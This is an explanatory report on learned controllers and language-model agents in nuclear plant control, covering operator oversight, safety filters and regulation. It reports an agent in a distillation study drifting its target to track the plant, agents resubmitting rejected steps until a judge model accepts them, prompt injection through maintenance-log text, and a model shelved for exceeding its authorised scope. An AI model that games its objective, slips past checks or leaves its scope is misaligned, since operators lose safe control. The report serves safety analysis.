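Engineers can also prove that the new network's commands stay close to the old one's. Suppose an earlier proof showed that power stays at least 2 points inside its limit. If a verification tool shows that the difference in commands can't move power by more than 1 point at any time covered by that proof, power will still stay within the limit. This works best for small updates and requires the earlier proof to have left some margin.

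Frequent retraining makes operating experience very weak statistical evidence. If a controller receives new weights every month, each version has at most a month's record in a plant. A month without a trip shows, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the controller causes fewer than 36 trips a year. To show that it causes fewer than one a year, the owner would have to run the same version for three years without a trip, or build up those three years across several similar plants.

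The digital twin also needs retraining. After each update, earlier comparisons between the twin and the plant may no longer hold, nor may any test results that relied on them, so engineers have to repeat at least some of the comparisons and tests.

Engineers can run fixed, repeatable scenarios on every new version of the controller and see at once if something has got worse. But the more often they reuse the scenarios, the weaker a pass becomes as evidence that the controller obeys the rules. Suppose a faulty controller has a 5 per cent chance of passing the set, and the team retrains it after each failure and tries again. If every version is equally faulty and their results are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 versions passes is 64 per cent. To avoid this, assessors need to keep some scenarios hidden from the developers and replace them after use.

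## Can human operators notice and correct the AI's mistakes?

Tests and proofs cannot cover every situation, and the usual reassurance is that a human operator will remain in charge. The operator must then recognise a bad decision before it does harm and know a better alternative. Whether the operator can do this depends largely on how quickly the decision takes effect.

### How much time does an operator have?

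Control rods can change a reactor's power within seconds. At a reactivity of 0.001, power growing at PUR-1's rate rises from 100 to 109 per cent, the usual setpoint for automatic shutdown, in about five seconds unless temperature feedback slows it. An operator looking at another screen would probably learn of the problem from the shutdown.

Boron acts over minutes, and the boron controller that ENS Paris-Saclay and Framatome tested makes a decision about every ten minutes. That is about 48 decisions in an eight-hour shift, few enough for a person to review each one. A controller that moves rods every second makes 28,800 decisions in the same shift. Xenon changes over hours, so operators can examine a whole day's load-following plan before the power starts to change.

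| Decision | Time for review | What a person can review |
|---|---|---|
| Rod movement every second | About a second | Only the settings, such as the power target and limits |
| Boron or water every ten minutes | Minutes | Each proposal |
| Load-following plan for a day | Hours | The whole plan, with a simulation of its effects |

But mistakes in the slower decisions also take longer to appear. If a crew approves a large power cut at the start of an eight-hour shift, xenon will be near its peak when the next crew takes over.

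*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which shaped later research on operators, also divides failures by speed. Bainbridge argues that people can shut a plant down by hand if they have several minutes to work out what is happening. If a failure takes seconds, as in her example of a pressurised-water reactor, the response has to be automatic. If no reliable automatic response exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she says, nobody should build the plant.

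### The ironies of automation

Designers often automate a plant because they consider its operators unreliable. But they leave the operators with the tasks that designers could not work out how to automate, including the hardest cases. Bainbridge points out that an operator usually takes over when something has gone wrong, and so needs more skill than usual despite long periods with no chance to practise.

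Experienced operators move a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while inexperienced ones make it swing around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has only watched a screen for a year may control the plant like a beginner. That operator will also find it hard to tell whether a swing comes from the original fault or from their own corrections.

Operators also need to know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge reports that manual operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to find out. That is longer than the interval between boron decisions, so an operator who has to take over suddenly may need to act before understanding the situation.

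Watching for rare faults is also hard. Bainbridge cites laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could keep their attention on a display where little happened for only about half an hour. A control room is busier than those experiments, so half an hour is not a measured limit for reactor operators, but the room becomes more like the experiments as the controller improves.

Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose a leak grows by 0.1 kilograms a second every minute, and the pumps can replace up to 10 kilograms a second. A controller that keeps the water level constant will hide the leak from anyone watching the level for 100 minutes. By the time the level starts to fall, the pumps are already at full capacity. Their flow was rising all along, so an alarm on pump flow would reveal the leak much earlier than an alarm on the level.

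Skraaning (2024), in *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants*, describes "systemic" failures, in which automation contributes to an accident without necessarily being broken itself. Examples include automatic systems that work against each other, and automation that keeps pursuing its goals after a component has failed unnoticed. Goal misgeneralisation would look much the same to an operator, because the software would run normally and no fault alarm would sound.

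Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period each shift, or practise on a simulator where this is impractical. A simulator cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so she says training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need an operator to step in, may require the most spending on operator training.

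### Advice, approval and veto

Designers can give operators different amounts of authority over the software, which researchers call levels of automation. At one level, the software recommends an action and the operator carries it out. Under management by consent, the software acts once the operator agrees. Under management by exception, it acts unless the operator intervenes, although it may still need approval for critical decisions. At the highest level, the software runs the plant and people serve as a backup.

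A distracted operator delays decisions under the approval system but lets them all through under the veto system. Delays can also be unsafe, because waiting ten minutes to add boron can let xenon push the axial offset past its limit. Designers therefore have to decide what the software should do if nobody responds.

Schreck, Matthews and colleagues (2025) compared the two systems in *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure*. About 40 students, working alone, followed an emergency procedure on a nuclear plant simulator. On average, they rated time pressure at 19 out of 100 with approval and 28 with a veto. With the veto, they responded about a fifth faster to a second task, which suggests that they had more attention to spare even though they felt more hurried. Overall workload was 22 with approval and 25 with a veto, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment measured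 workload and trust, not how often the students caught the automation's mistakes, so it does not show which system is safer.

### Halden's boundaries between people and AI

*AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, July 2026) proposes deciding where AI belongs by its place in the control loop, which includes the operators and everything else that directly affects the plant in real time. Bye is a researcher at a long-running international research programme on reactor control rooms in Halden, Norway.

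The innermost part of the loop contains controllers for single tasks, such as keeping a tank at the right level. Bye considers a learned controller plausible here if it has few enough inputs and outputs for engineers to test it for its intended use, and if separate safety systems limit the consequences of a failure. He cites a learned level controller from the chemical industry that worked perfectly after training, where PID control was unusable. The emergency shutdown system surrounds this inner loop. Bye does not think it is ready for AI, since the nuclear industry has been wary of even ordinary digital equipment there.

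In the control room, AI might filter alarms, suggest a diagnosis or carry out procedures, and its safety depends partly on how operators respond to it. Outside the control loop, engineers who use AI for maintenance or to search operating records have more time to check its answers. But bad maintenance can leave a hidden fault that appears only when the plant needs the equipment. A search tool also becomes part of the control loop if somebody uses it to advise operators during an event.

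Bye notes that AI developers may be satisfied with correct answers 94 per cent of the time, while nuclear process control works with failure rates of around one in a million. If both figures refer to single decisions, the AI fails 60,000 times as often as it should. If an operator were the only safeguard, they could miss only one in every 60,000 of its mistakes.

He concludes that AI should not work in the control loop or on safety systems without human oversight and control. He makes a partial exception for places where the worst accident would do little harm, such as a remote underground site or the moon. But he asks whether there can be "human oversight without human insight", and whether people who have only ever monitored a plant will be able to intervene. He reports no experiment that answers these questions. For fast decisions, his case for safety rests mainly on limiting what the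 controller can do and on the separate shutdown system.

### Do operators lose track of an automated plant?

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, summarise their earlier analysis of 18 studies. With more automation, people performed better and had less work while it functioned, but they were less aware of what was happening, and they performed worse when it failed. Some researchers compare this to a tree, which falls harder the taller it is. Few of the 18 studies involved professional operators in realistic settings.

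*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) looked for the same pattern among licensed crews who carried out procedures with different amounts of automatic help in a full nuclear plant simulator. With more automation, the crews' awareness increased and they handled failures no worse.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the failure in this experiment was a valve that would not close, while the automation itself kept working. They also objected that eight crews may be too few to reveal a difference, and that the awareness test covered which measurements mattered, not their current values. The crews' own ratings did suggest that they felt further out of the loop with more automation.

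The objection about the valve matters most for AI. The experiment shows that crews can cope with broken equipment while a working program helps them, which is much easier than noticing that the program is wrong. The other objections leave the question of awareness open. Unlike the crew experiment, Tao (2021) found that operators using highly automated emergency procedures were less aware of the plant's condition, although they had less work and performed well.

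### When the AI's advice is wrong

Some of the clearest evidence on misleading AI comes from medicine. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses monitored patients remotely and judged how likely each was to need urgent care. Accurate AI predictions improved their performance by 50 to 60 per cent. When the predictions were most wrong, their performance worsened by more than 100 per cent, even if the data shown alongside the predictions contradicted them.

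AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* reports that the nurses did not reliably recognise when the AI was right or wrong. It does not attribute this to a lack of effort, so telling operators to be more careful would probably not solve the problem. Reactor operators train for years on a particular plant, which may protect them better than the students' limited training did. But like the nurses, they have to use measurements on a screen to infer the state of something they cannot see.

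The interface can make operators less likely to correct the AI's mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people who checked labels suggested by AI. They corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra effort, and people with a favourable view of AI also corrected fewer. In a control room, an operator who can accept the AI's proposals with one click but has to write a justification for rejecting them will probably accept too many. The effect of time pressure is less clear. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, cites some experiments in which time pressure increased people's reliance on automation and others in which it reduced it.

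Bye suggests what he calls a wild idea: having a language model give operators good and bad advice at random to keep them alert. Bainbridge warned against something similar in 1983, because operators stop trusting a computer whose failures have been artificially increased. Airport security software offers a possible compromise. It sometimes adds a fictitious weapon to an X-ray image and tells the screener afterwards. A reactor's software could occasionally propose a bad boron change, block it even if the operator approved it, and then reveal the test. This would also measure how many mistakes operators catch, although they might behave differently if they learned to recognise the tests.

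### Do explanations help?

An explanation can give an operator a reason to reject bad advice or make that advice more convincing. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews experiments that found both effects. Explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's answer was easier than doing the task alone, but in other cases they could increase it.

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports that AI explanations improved the performance of 48 workers inspecting products at a Siemens factory in Switzerland. The workers had an average of 13.8 years' experience and knew the products well. It probably helped that inspectors can check the AI's claims by looking at the product.

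Explanations can also raise accuracy without improving people's judgement. According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, a 2026 experiment on diagnosing skin disease found that every type of explanation made non-experts more accurate, largely because they deferred to the AI. Explanations from a language model were especially persuasive. Deferring improves results while the AI is usually right, but it removes the independent check a human supervisor is supposed to provide.

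Reactor operators can check an AI's explanation most easily if it includes a forecast. "Adding boron because xenon is falling" sounds plausible whether or not it is true. "Without boron, the axial offset will move from 2 to 3 points in the next ten minutes" gives the operator something to compare with the instruments. Bye makes a related distinction between explaining the inner workings of a system, which he thinks is probably impossible for AI, and explaining the reasons for its conclusions. A forecast won't expose a sensor error that affects both the software and the operator's display, so the operator would need a measurement from another source.

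Another approach is to have people make their own decision before they see the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* reports that this reduces over-reliance. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, people who had judged a pair of faces first were sceptical of advice that contradicted them. They felt more confident when they rejected wrong advice than when they made an error, but no more confident when they accepted correct advice. They may therefore sometimes reject advice they should take.

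Operators can't make their own decision before seeing the AI's proposal for rod movements. Doing so for boron would be a lot of work, because they would have to do the whole job 48 times a shift and then compare answers. Bainbridge mentions an experiment in which computer help made performance worse because people still made the decisions themselves and had the added work of checking the computer. A plant could ask for an independent decision on a few randomly chosen proposals and on every large or unusual one.

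### One operator, several reactors

Some companies that design small reactors want to run several from one control room, and remote sites could also share a control room. Arigi and Eitrheim (2024), in *Staffing in Small Modular Reactors*, tested this at Halden with 20 licensed operators from the United States and Sweden. Four crews of two and four crews of three each ran six simulated reactors.

In one scenario, a fault made a reactor's power rise abnormally. All the three-person crews saw the rise on the large overview screen within seconds, while the two-person crews missed it for at least a few minutes. The larger crews could spare someone to watch all six reactors. When the work got harder, the smaller crews stopped checking all of each other's actions and relied more on alarms. Yet the two groups rated their workload similarly, so asking operators whether they are coping may not reveal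 that they have stopped watching.

The operators were new to this type of plant, and the first two crews had less practical training than the others. The scenarios lasted no more than about 20 minutes, which was too short to study boredom. Earlier research cited by Arigi and Eitrheim shows that performance depends on more than crew size. In a simulated plant with passive safety features, crews of two outperformed crews of four. In a 2010 experiment, three-person crews performed their tasks better with one reactor than with two, but were more aware of the plant's condition with two.

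The chance of two problems at once rises quickly with the number of reactors. If each reactor needs the operator's attention 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others, two reactors will both need it at once 0.25 per cent of the time. With six reactors, at least two will need it at once 3.3 per cent of the time, about 13 times as often. The crews at Halden disliked handling several failures together and preferred to deal with them one by one.

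Learned controllers undermine the assumption that reactors fail independently. If six reactors run the same policy and the grid sends all of them an unfamiliar demand, they may all make the same mistake in the same minute, and the operator would have six emergencies to handle. Running different controllers or updating one reactor at a time would reduce this risk, but the operator would then have to learn several kinds of behaviour.

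A remote operator also depends on a communications link. If the link fails, nobody can approve or veto anything, so each reactor must be able to reach a safe state without an operator. *A Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Taxonomy for Small Modular Reactors (SMR)* (2026), from the Swedish nuclear regulator SSM, notes that no reliable operating data yet supports the assumption that small reactors need fewer operators.

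### People make mistakes too

Supporters of automation can argue that human control is a poor standard of safety. At Three Mile Island, the emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators cut their flow. In the 18 studies that Wickens and colleagues analysed, automation also improved routine performance, and most of a plant's operation is routine. Accurate AI helped the nurses a great deal, so refusing its advice altogether would mean losing that benefit.

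Automation also shifts some human error from operators to designers. Bainbridge argues that designers' errors can be a major source of operating problems, though she admits that figures are scarce because those who collect them are reluctant to publish. Skraaning cites the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, in which the automation worked as its designers intended but became uncontrollable when it received unreliable data.

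Human intervention can do harm. Suppose one in 1,000 of a controller's proposals is bad, and an operator rejects 90 per cent of bad proposals and 1 per cent of good ones. Over 1,000 proposals, the operator will on average make about ten mistaken rejections and 0.9 correct ones, so about one rejection in twelve is correct. An operator who learns this from experience has a good reason to stop objecting, but then the bad proposal would go through.

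Whether those ten mistakes matter depends on what happens after a rejection. If the operator has to control the reactor by hand, each mistake gives someone out of practice a chance to make a new error. If a well-tested conventional controller takes over, a mistaken rejection may reduce efficiency only a little, so the operator can object whenever something looks wrong.

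## What changes when the controller is a language-model agent?

A trained control policy takes a fixed list of measurements and returns a fixed kind of command, such as a rod speed. A language-model agent works with text, using a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. The agent's software gives the model a written goal, the plant's procedures, its current readings and a list of tools. A tool is a function the model can call by writing its name and some values, for example to read a temperature or open a valve. The software runs the call, adds the result to the text and has the model choose the next step. This repeats until the task is finished or the software stops the process.

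Operators can therefore state goals and rules in ordinary words. The NRC's flux rule needs a formula, a counter and an exemption before a policy can follow it. A language-model agent can take the rule as the NRC wrote it, along with the commentary explaining its purpose. Changing the rule then means editing a sentence instead of retraining a network.

A written rule is only part of the model's input. It makes some outputs more likely than others, but nothing in the model prevents an output that breaks the rule. Suppose the instructions say to raise power by at most 3 points a minute, and the agent can call a function that raises power by a chosen amount. The agent may still request 5 points. If the function rejects any request above 3, the agent could still request 3 points twice in the same minute. The function can enforce the rule only if it also tracks the total increase over the past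 minute.

Text is also harder to check than numbers. Verification tools can bound a small network's commands over a range of temperatures, but there is no comparable range of possible sentences. And because an agent takes its goals from text, a stray remark in a maintenance log can act as an instruction, a weakness that a PID controller doesn't have. (The rod controller that Lee and colleagues trained is a language model too, but it only turns a power target into rod commands, so it is closer to a trained policy.)

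### Restarting a simulated reactor

In *Empirical Evaluation of Single-Agent and Multi-Agent LLM Systems for Nuclear Reactor Control* (2026), Cha, Kim and colleagues at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute had agents trip and restart a simulated reactor. The procedure has 26 steps and 66 actions, including moving the rods, diluting the boron until the chain reaction resumes, raising power and connecting the turbine to the grid. In one version, a single model did everything. In the other, a planner drafted the actions, a leader approved or rejected them, and an executor carried them out. Across 100 trials of each version, the completion rate was 66.12 per cent for the single agent and 78.46 per cent for the three-part version.

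The paper defines this rate as the percentage of scenarios completed successfully, but 100 trials can only produce whole percentages, and neither figure is whole. Both figures match a count of steps (1,719 and 2,040 out of 2,600), so they are probably the average share of steps completed. In that case, fewer runs reached the end than the reported rates. Most errors came in the second half of the procedure. If every failed run got through the first 13 steps, at most 32 per cent of the single agent's runs and 57 per cent of the three-part version's were complete.

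Small error rates add up over long procedures. If errors are independent, an agent that gets each action right 99 per cent of the time completes a 66-action procedure without error in 52 per cent of runs. To do so in 99 per cent of runs, it could get at most about one action in 6,600 wrong.

The single agent failed mainly because text accumulated during the run and constraints it had retrieved earlier stopped having any effect. So a rule stated in words can stop working partway through a job. In the three-part version, the leader stopped faulty plans before they reached the simulator, but sometimes the planner never produced an acceptable one and the run stalled. A stall is usually better than a wrong command, though somebody would have to take over a reactor partway through dilution. The leader is also another copy of the same model, so it may share the planner's blind spots.

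Both versions used GPT-4o as released in August 2024, so the scores understate what current models could do, though by how much is unknown. Cha and colleagues don't report how human operators perform on the same task or how often the software's built-in safety checks rejected a command. The average run took less than four minutes. Unless the simulator ran far faster than real time, the experiment tested whether an agent could issue the right commands in the right order, not whether it could manage a plant for hours.

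Much of a procedure can be automated without a language model. Lee and Kim took a simulated small reactor from zero to full power in 7 hours and 43 minutes, using if-then rules for steps with a clear trigger, such as starting the turbine. They used a learned policy only for the boron dilution. It settled close to the interim target of 8 per cent power, while a one-line rule overshot. They report that the run broke no operating limits. Engineers can read and test every if-then rule, but the rules cover only the procedure they were written for. The main reason to consider a language-model agent is that it might handle a procedure nobody had programmed.

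### Agents above conventional controllers

Designers can keep the agent away from the actuators by having it choose a setpoint or a procedure every few minutes. A PID or predictive controller then moves the valves and rods, and the protection system stays separate. *From Detection to Action*, a 2026 study of agents that respond to faults, describes models in other industries that supervise existing controllers, as well as models that adjust a thermostat or fan directly.

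This design limits how fast and how far the agent can push the plant. Software can reject setpoints outside an approved range and make the plant approach new ones gradually. If the agent stops responding, the conventional controller can hold the last setpoint. But it will also drive the plant toward a bad setpoint. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a temperature target that is numerically valid but unreachable because the cooling is already at its maximum.

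A more cautious option is to use the language model only before operation. *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* (2026) trains language models to propose the constants for a PID controller. Engineers can test those constants in simulation, and the plant can then run without a language model.

The most informative test of an agent that sets targets comes from chemistry. In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, Rosenthal (2026) simulated a distillation column, which separates a mixture of two substances. The lighter substance should make up 99 per cent of the top product and 1 per cent of the bottom product. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a recent model but not one of the strongest, set both targets every five minutes, and a predictive controller carried them out. Rosenthal compared this setup with the same kind of predictive controller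 using fixed targets.

| Task | Fixed targets | Agent sets targets |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the specification from unusual conditions | 162.1 | 58.6 |
| Stay on specification after a disturbance | 0.38 | 3.90 |

Each figure is the accumulated error in the products' composition that 95 per cent of runs stayed below. The agent did much better than the predictive controller at the first task, probably because that controller relies on a linear approximation of the column that fits badly in unusual conditions. The agent did ten times worse at the second task, which is most of what a plant controller does. About 416 of the agent's 800 runs at the first task broke down, and the error figure probably leaves them out, which would make the agent's performance look better than it was.

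Putting the agent above PID controllers instead increased the error. After a 20 per cent rise in the feed, the typical error was 1.02 with the agent and 0.33 with PID alone. Rosenthal concludes that predictive control should remain the default and that an agent should be used only where the plant needs new targets.

The results also depend on the model. Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Super was worse than fixed targets at handling disturbances too, but only by a factor of about 1.7 to 2. Two other models never gave their answers in the required format, one in 20 trials and the other in 10.

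### An instruction with two meanings

In one set of ten runs, the feed was already 20 per cent above normal and then rose again. In six of them, the agent abandoned the specification and kept changing its target to match the bottom product as it became less pure, so the plant always seemed close to its target. In one unchecked run, the lighter substance reached 69 per cent of the product instead of the intended 1 per cent.

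The agent's instructions were to minimise the accumulated error, but they didn't specify what the error was measured against, so they could mean either "hold the specification" or "keep the target close to the plant". This is goal misspecification in words instead of numbers. After Rosenthal added one clarifying instruction, none of the next ten runs drifted.

| Set-up | Typical error | Largest error |
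|---|---|---|
| Agent with original instructions | 6.40 | 11.46 |
| Same agent with a safety filter | 0.49 | 0.77 |
| Agent with one added instruction, no filter | 0.13 | 0.13 |

Stating goals in words has a real advantage here, because correcting a reward would have required retraining. But Rosenthal first had to notice the fault and work out its cause. Ten runs without drift show only, with 95 per cent confidence, that the drift rate in those conditions is below 26 per cent. The added instruction also worked in two other operating conditions, but Rosenthal tested it with only one model and one kind of disturbance.

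As with a retrained network, any change to the model or its software makes earlier test results less reliable. Rosenthal notes that companies can change commercial models between calls without notice. He used a model whose weights anyone can download, but the hosting company's software left its step-by-step reasoning on even though his program was set to turn it off. A plant's owner would therefore need to run a fixed copy of both the model and its software.

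### Checking each command

The safety filter in this experiment copies the state of the simulated column, runs the copy forward 30 minutes with the agent's proposed targets, and compares the result with nine limits. If the run breaks any limit, the filter substitutes the last targets it accepted.

The filter held the lighter substance in the bottom product to about its limit of 3 per cent but did not return it to the specified 1 per cent. Each early step of the drift was safe for the next 30 minutes, so the filter accepted it. By the time the filter intervened, the last target it had accepted had drifted too. It enforced the safety limits correctly while the agent still pursued the wrong goal. A second check that compares each target with the operators' specification would catch the drift sooner.

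The filter also blocked many sensible commands. The specification for the top product, 99 per cent, was also the filter's upper limit, so any overshoot counted as a violation. This overlap accounted for 534 of the 590 blocked proposals. In one operating condition, the filter rejected the specification itself at the first step and, with no earlier target to fall back on, ended all 50 runs. Setting the target slightly inside the limit would fix this. Still, 318 of the blocks replaced a harmful proposal with the correct specification.

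The filter would perform worse in a real plant, because here it made its predictions with the same simulation that stood in for the plant.

Nuclear researchers are building similar checks but have published less evidence about them. *Pre-Execution Dual-Gate Verification and Dynamic Procedure Reconfiguration for LLM Agent System* (Kim, Baek and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with two checks between an agent's plan and a simulated reactor. The first tests whether the equipment needed for a step is working. The second applies fixed rules, such as temperature limits, and then has a language model judge the remaining risk. If a step fails a check, the agent rewrites it and submits it again. The system behaved as intended in three constructed scenarios, which illustrate how it works but don't measure how often it would fail.

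If the language model in the second check can only reject steps that the fixed rules allow, its mistakes may block a useful step but can't let through one that the rules forbid. If it can override the rules, they no longer guarantee anything. In either case, an agent that keeps rewriting and resubmitting a dangerous step may eventually find a wording that the model accepts.

*A Traceable AI-Agent Operation Framework Using Graph-Based Procedures* (Park, McComb and colleagues, 2026) describes software that limits which actions an agent can take. The software turns a nuclear procedure into a diagram of steps and branches, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, chooses from a list of actions tied to the current step. The software checks that the chosen action is on the list and that the simulator can carry it out. It does not yet check whether the action serves the purpose of the step, so an agent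 could start a permitted pump at the wrong moment.

Their system also records every action, accepted or rejected, and the state of the plant before it. The log includes the agent's stated reason, but Park and colleagues don't assume that this is how the model actually reached its choice. Investigators would rely on the sequence of actions and plant states, which is sensible because a fluent explanation can mislead them as easily as it can mislead operators.

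### The December 2025 guidance

On 3 December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, from seven countries in all, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which covers AI in the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. It says that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings because it is unreliable, including in its tendency to state plausible falsehoods.

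The guidance, which is voluntary, allows for language models elsewhere in a plant, mostly in business networks, where they can work on data exported from the control equipment. It favors connections that send data out without giving the AI access to that equipment. Where AI controls equipment, the guidance recommends keeping a person in the loop and setting thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. The risks it lists include prompt injection, in which someone deliberately plants instructions in text that a model will process.

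Under this advice, a language model should not decide whether to trip a reactor. It is less clear whether the model should choose setpoints. Running at 100 per cent power is normally a production decision, but it becomes a safety decision after a coolant pump fails, and the agent may not have been told about the failure. A real plant that relied on approval from the risk-judging model in Kim and colleagues' system would also conflict with the advice.

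Supporters of agents can reply that models have improved quickly in the ten months since the guidance came out. Better models should make fewer factual mistakes, but they won't necessarily follow their instructions. In September 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Reuters, OpenAI shelved the planned release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra after it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. *NuHF Claw* (2026), a proposal for an AI adviser in nuclear control rooms, argues that most agent software is built to complete tasks, not to contain risk. A plant needs limits that hold even when the agent doesn't follow its instructions, so they have to be built into the tools, the filter and the protection system as well as written in the agent's instructions.

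### Real equipment and China's plan

Researchers have begun connecting language models to real machines, though not to power reactors. *Machine Learning Meets High-Energy Nuclear Physics* (2026) reports that the Advanced Light Source, a particle accelerator in California that produces X-rays, has deployed the first accelerator control system driven by a language model. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) connected OpenAI's ChatGPT to a physical test loop for small-reactor research. The model answered operators' questions and could send commands to the loop. A mistake on either machine is far less dangerous than one at a power reactor.

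The most ambitious published plan is the Chinese Academy of Sciences' "AI for ADANES", a road map for using AI to run ADANES, its proposed nuclear energy system. According to the Institute of Modern Physics' *AI Road Map Unveiled to Advance Intelligent Nuclear Energy Systems* (2026), the road map has five layers: shared data, models of the physics, control of the physical equipment, coordination of AI agents, and continuous improvement.

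Unlike an ordinary reactor, ADANES has a subcritical core, meaning that k stays below 1 and the chain reaction cannot sustain itself. A particle accelerator supplies the missing neutrons, so switching off the beam stops the reaction, although the fuel still needs cooling. The plant therefore has a simple way to stop a bad controller, but the controller's decisions can still cause harm. For a steady beam, power is proportional to 1/(1 − k), so if k rose from 0.97 to 0.98, power would increase by half.

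He Yuan, the technical director of ADANES, said the approach is designed to reconcile opaque AI with the nuclear industry's strict safety requirements. The institute's announcement describes an architecture and a new alliance of research institutes and companies, but it doesn't describe any experiment in which the AI controlled anything. CiADS, the facility where engineers are to test ADANES, is still under construction.

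## What do regulators require of AI in plant control?

Nuclear regulators have written almost no rules specifically for AI. A learned controller has to meet the rules for any equipment that does the same job, and these depend mostly on how much harm a failure could do.

### Rules that already apply

Plants classify equipment by its importance to safety. The protection system belongs to the highest class, which has the strictest requirements for design, software and testing. The system that controls daily operation usually belongs to a lower class. International software standards make a similar distinction. IEC 60880 covers the most important category of functions, and IEC 62138 covers the two categories below it. A learned rod controller would therefore usually face less strict software rules than a learned trip system.

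In return, the plant's safety analysis cannot assume that the controller will work. US design criteria require the protection system to keep the fuel within its limits after any single malfunction of the equipment that controls reactivity, such as an accidental withdrawal of control rods. This requirement suits a learned controller quite well, because engineers can analyse the fastest withdrawal the rod drives allow and do not need to predict what the network will command.

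At existing US plants, only licensed operators may manipulate the controls, though the NRC has long accepted automatic rod controllers that operators supervise.

A newer rule in Part 53 deals directly with load-following. Part 53 is a set of licensing rules for commercial reactors that took effect on 29 April 2026, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Part 57*. It is a voluntary alternative to the older rules, so it binds only plants whose owners choose it (Campbell, 2026, *Navigating Nuclear*). The text in the eCFR, the government's online edition of US federal regulations, permits load-following only if at least one of three safeguards can immediately refuse a demand that could threaten safe operation or that the equipment's condition prevents it from meeting. The safeguard can be a protection system with more cautious setpoints than those otherwise used to protect the reactor, an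 automated control system, or an operator.

A learned controller might qualify as the automated control system, but one trained to follow demand is a poor choice for refusing it. If its reward penalizes breaking limits too lightly, it learns to accept demands it should refuse. The boron controller that ENS Paris-Saclay and Framatome tested could not refuse a demand. A plant that used it under Part 53 would need another system to do so, such as a reference governor, which reduces an unsafe power target to a safe one.

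Part 53 also covers equipment that can affect reactor power but isn't one of the reactor's controls. Plants may operate it only while an operator is monitoring conditions. For example, if a machine-learning program adjusted the pumps that feed the steam generators, a qualified operator would have to be watching the plant. At some reactors this could be a generally licensed operator, a category the NRC created for designs that can handle accidents without human help.

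### The three-regulator paper

In September 2024, the nuclear regulators of Canada (CNSC), Britain (ONR) and the United States (NRC) published joint principles, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. According to its disclaimer, the paper is neither a requirement nor guidance. If one regulator accepts a use of AI, the other two can still reject it.

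The paper ranks AI systems on two scales: how seriously a failure could affect safety or security, and how independently the system acts. Software that helps engineers design or maintain safety systems is high on the first scale but low on the second, since people can check its output before using it. Control and protection algorithms optimised by AI, for example, are high on both. People may not be able to check each command in time, so either the AI has to work properly or sturdier equipment has to limit the damage when it doesn't.

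A controller's rank depends on both how it works and what engineers connect it to. The learned model at PUR-1 acted without anyone approving each move, but if the rod it moved was the weak auxiliary one, a failure could have done little harm. The same model would rank far higher if it controlled a power reactor's main rods.

Failures that look harmless can also affect safety indirectly. The regulators give the example of AI that analyses turbine maintenance records and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then trips more often, each turbine trip can trip the reactor, and the protection system has to act more often than it should.

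Most of the advice on architecture aims to avoid the need to trust the AI. Conventional equipment should limit the AI's inputs and outputs, so that confidence depends on the system as a whole. Engineers should isolate the AI from other systems, monitor it for declining accuracy, and build it from small modules so they can trace faults. They should also use the simplest technology that will do the job, which may not be AI.

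Limits on output prevent only the harms their designers anticipated. A controller that acts every second and may move a bank of rods one step at a time can still withdraw the bank by 60 steps in a minute. Similarly, a limit on the speed of each drum would not have stopped the Michigan policy whose drums worked against each other. The conventional equipment therefore also has to check sequences and combinations of commands.

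The three regulators state that no method exists to quantify how likely an AI component is to fail, and that testing alone cannot give significant assurance that most AI systems are safe. The first claim is a little too strong, since failure-free tests can bound a fixed network's failure rate in the conditions tested. The regulators' practical advice doesn't depend on that claim: if engineers cannot show how often the AI fails, they should show that its failure is tolerable or that an independent and sufficiently reliable system will deal with it. For some uses, the consequences of failure may be so severe that AI is very hard to justify.

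The regulators also want plants to define how control passes from the AI to a person, and when the person may hand it back. For example, an operator who has taken over during a xenon transient needs to know whether the AI can safely resume control from the reactor's current state.

### Gaps in the US guidance

The Southwest Research Institute examined for the NRC whether the agency's rules could accommodate AI. According to the NRC, the institute's October 2024 report covered the regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways to meet the regulations and often contain more detail. The institute found potential gaps in 71 of the guides. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International describes eight kinds of gap.

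| Subject | Gap |
|---|---|
| Manual actions | Guides imply that people carry out tasks that AI could do |
| Periodic testing and monitoring | Same problem, and the largest group of guides |
| Special calculations | Too little guidance to judge calculations made with AI |
| Tests before and during start-up | AI may need extra tests, including for software malfunctions and safe failure |
| Software important to safety | Guides are adequate but may need additions for AI |
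| Habitable control rooms | Guides protect the people inside, who may be absent from an autonomous plant |
| Radiation protection | Guides reserve some tasks for certified professionals |
| Training | Unclear whether operators should still train on controls that AI runs |

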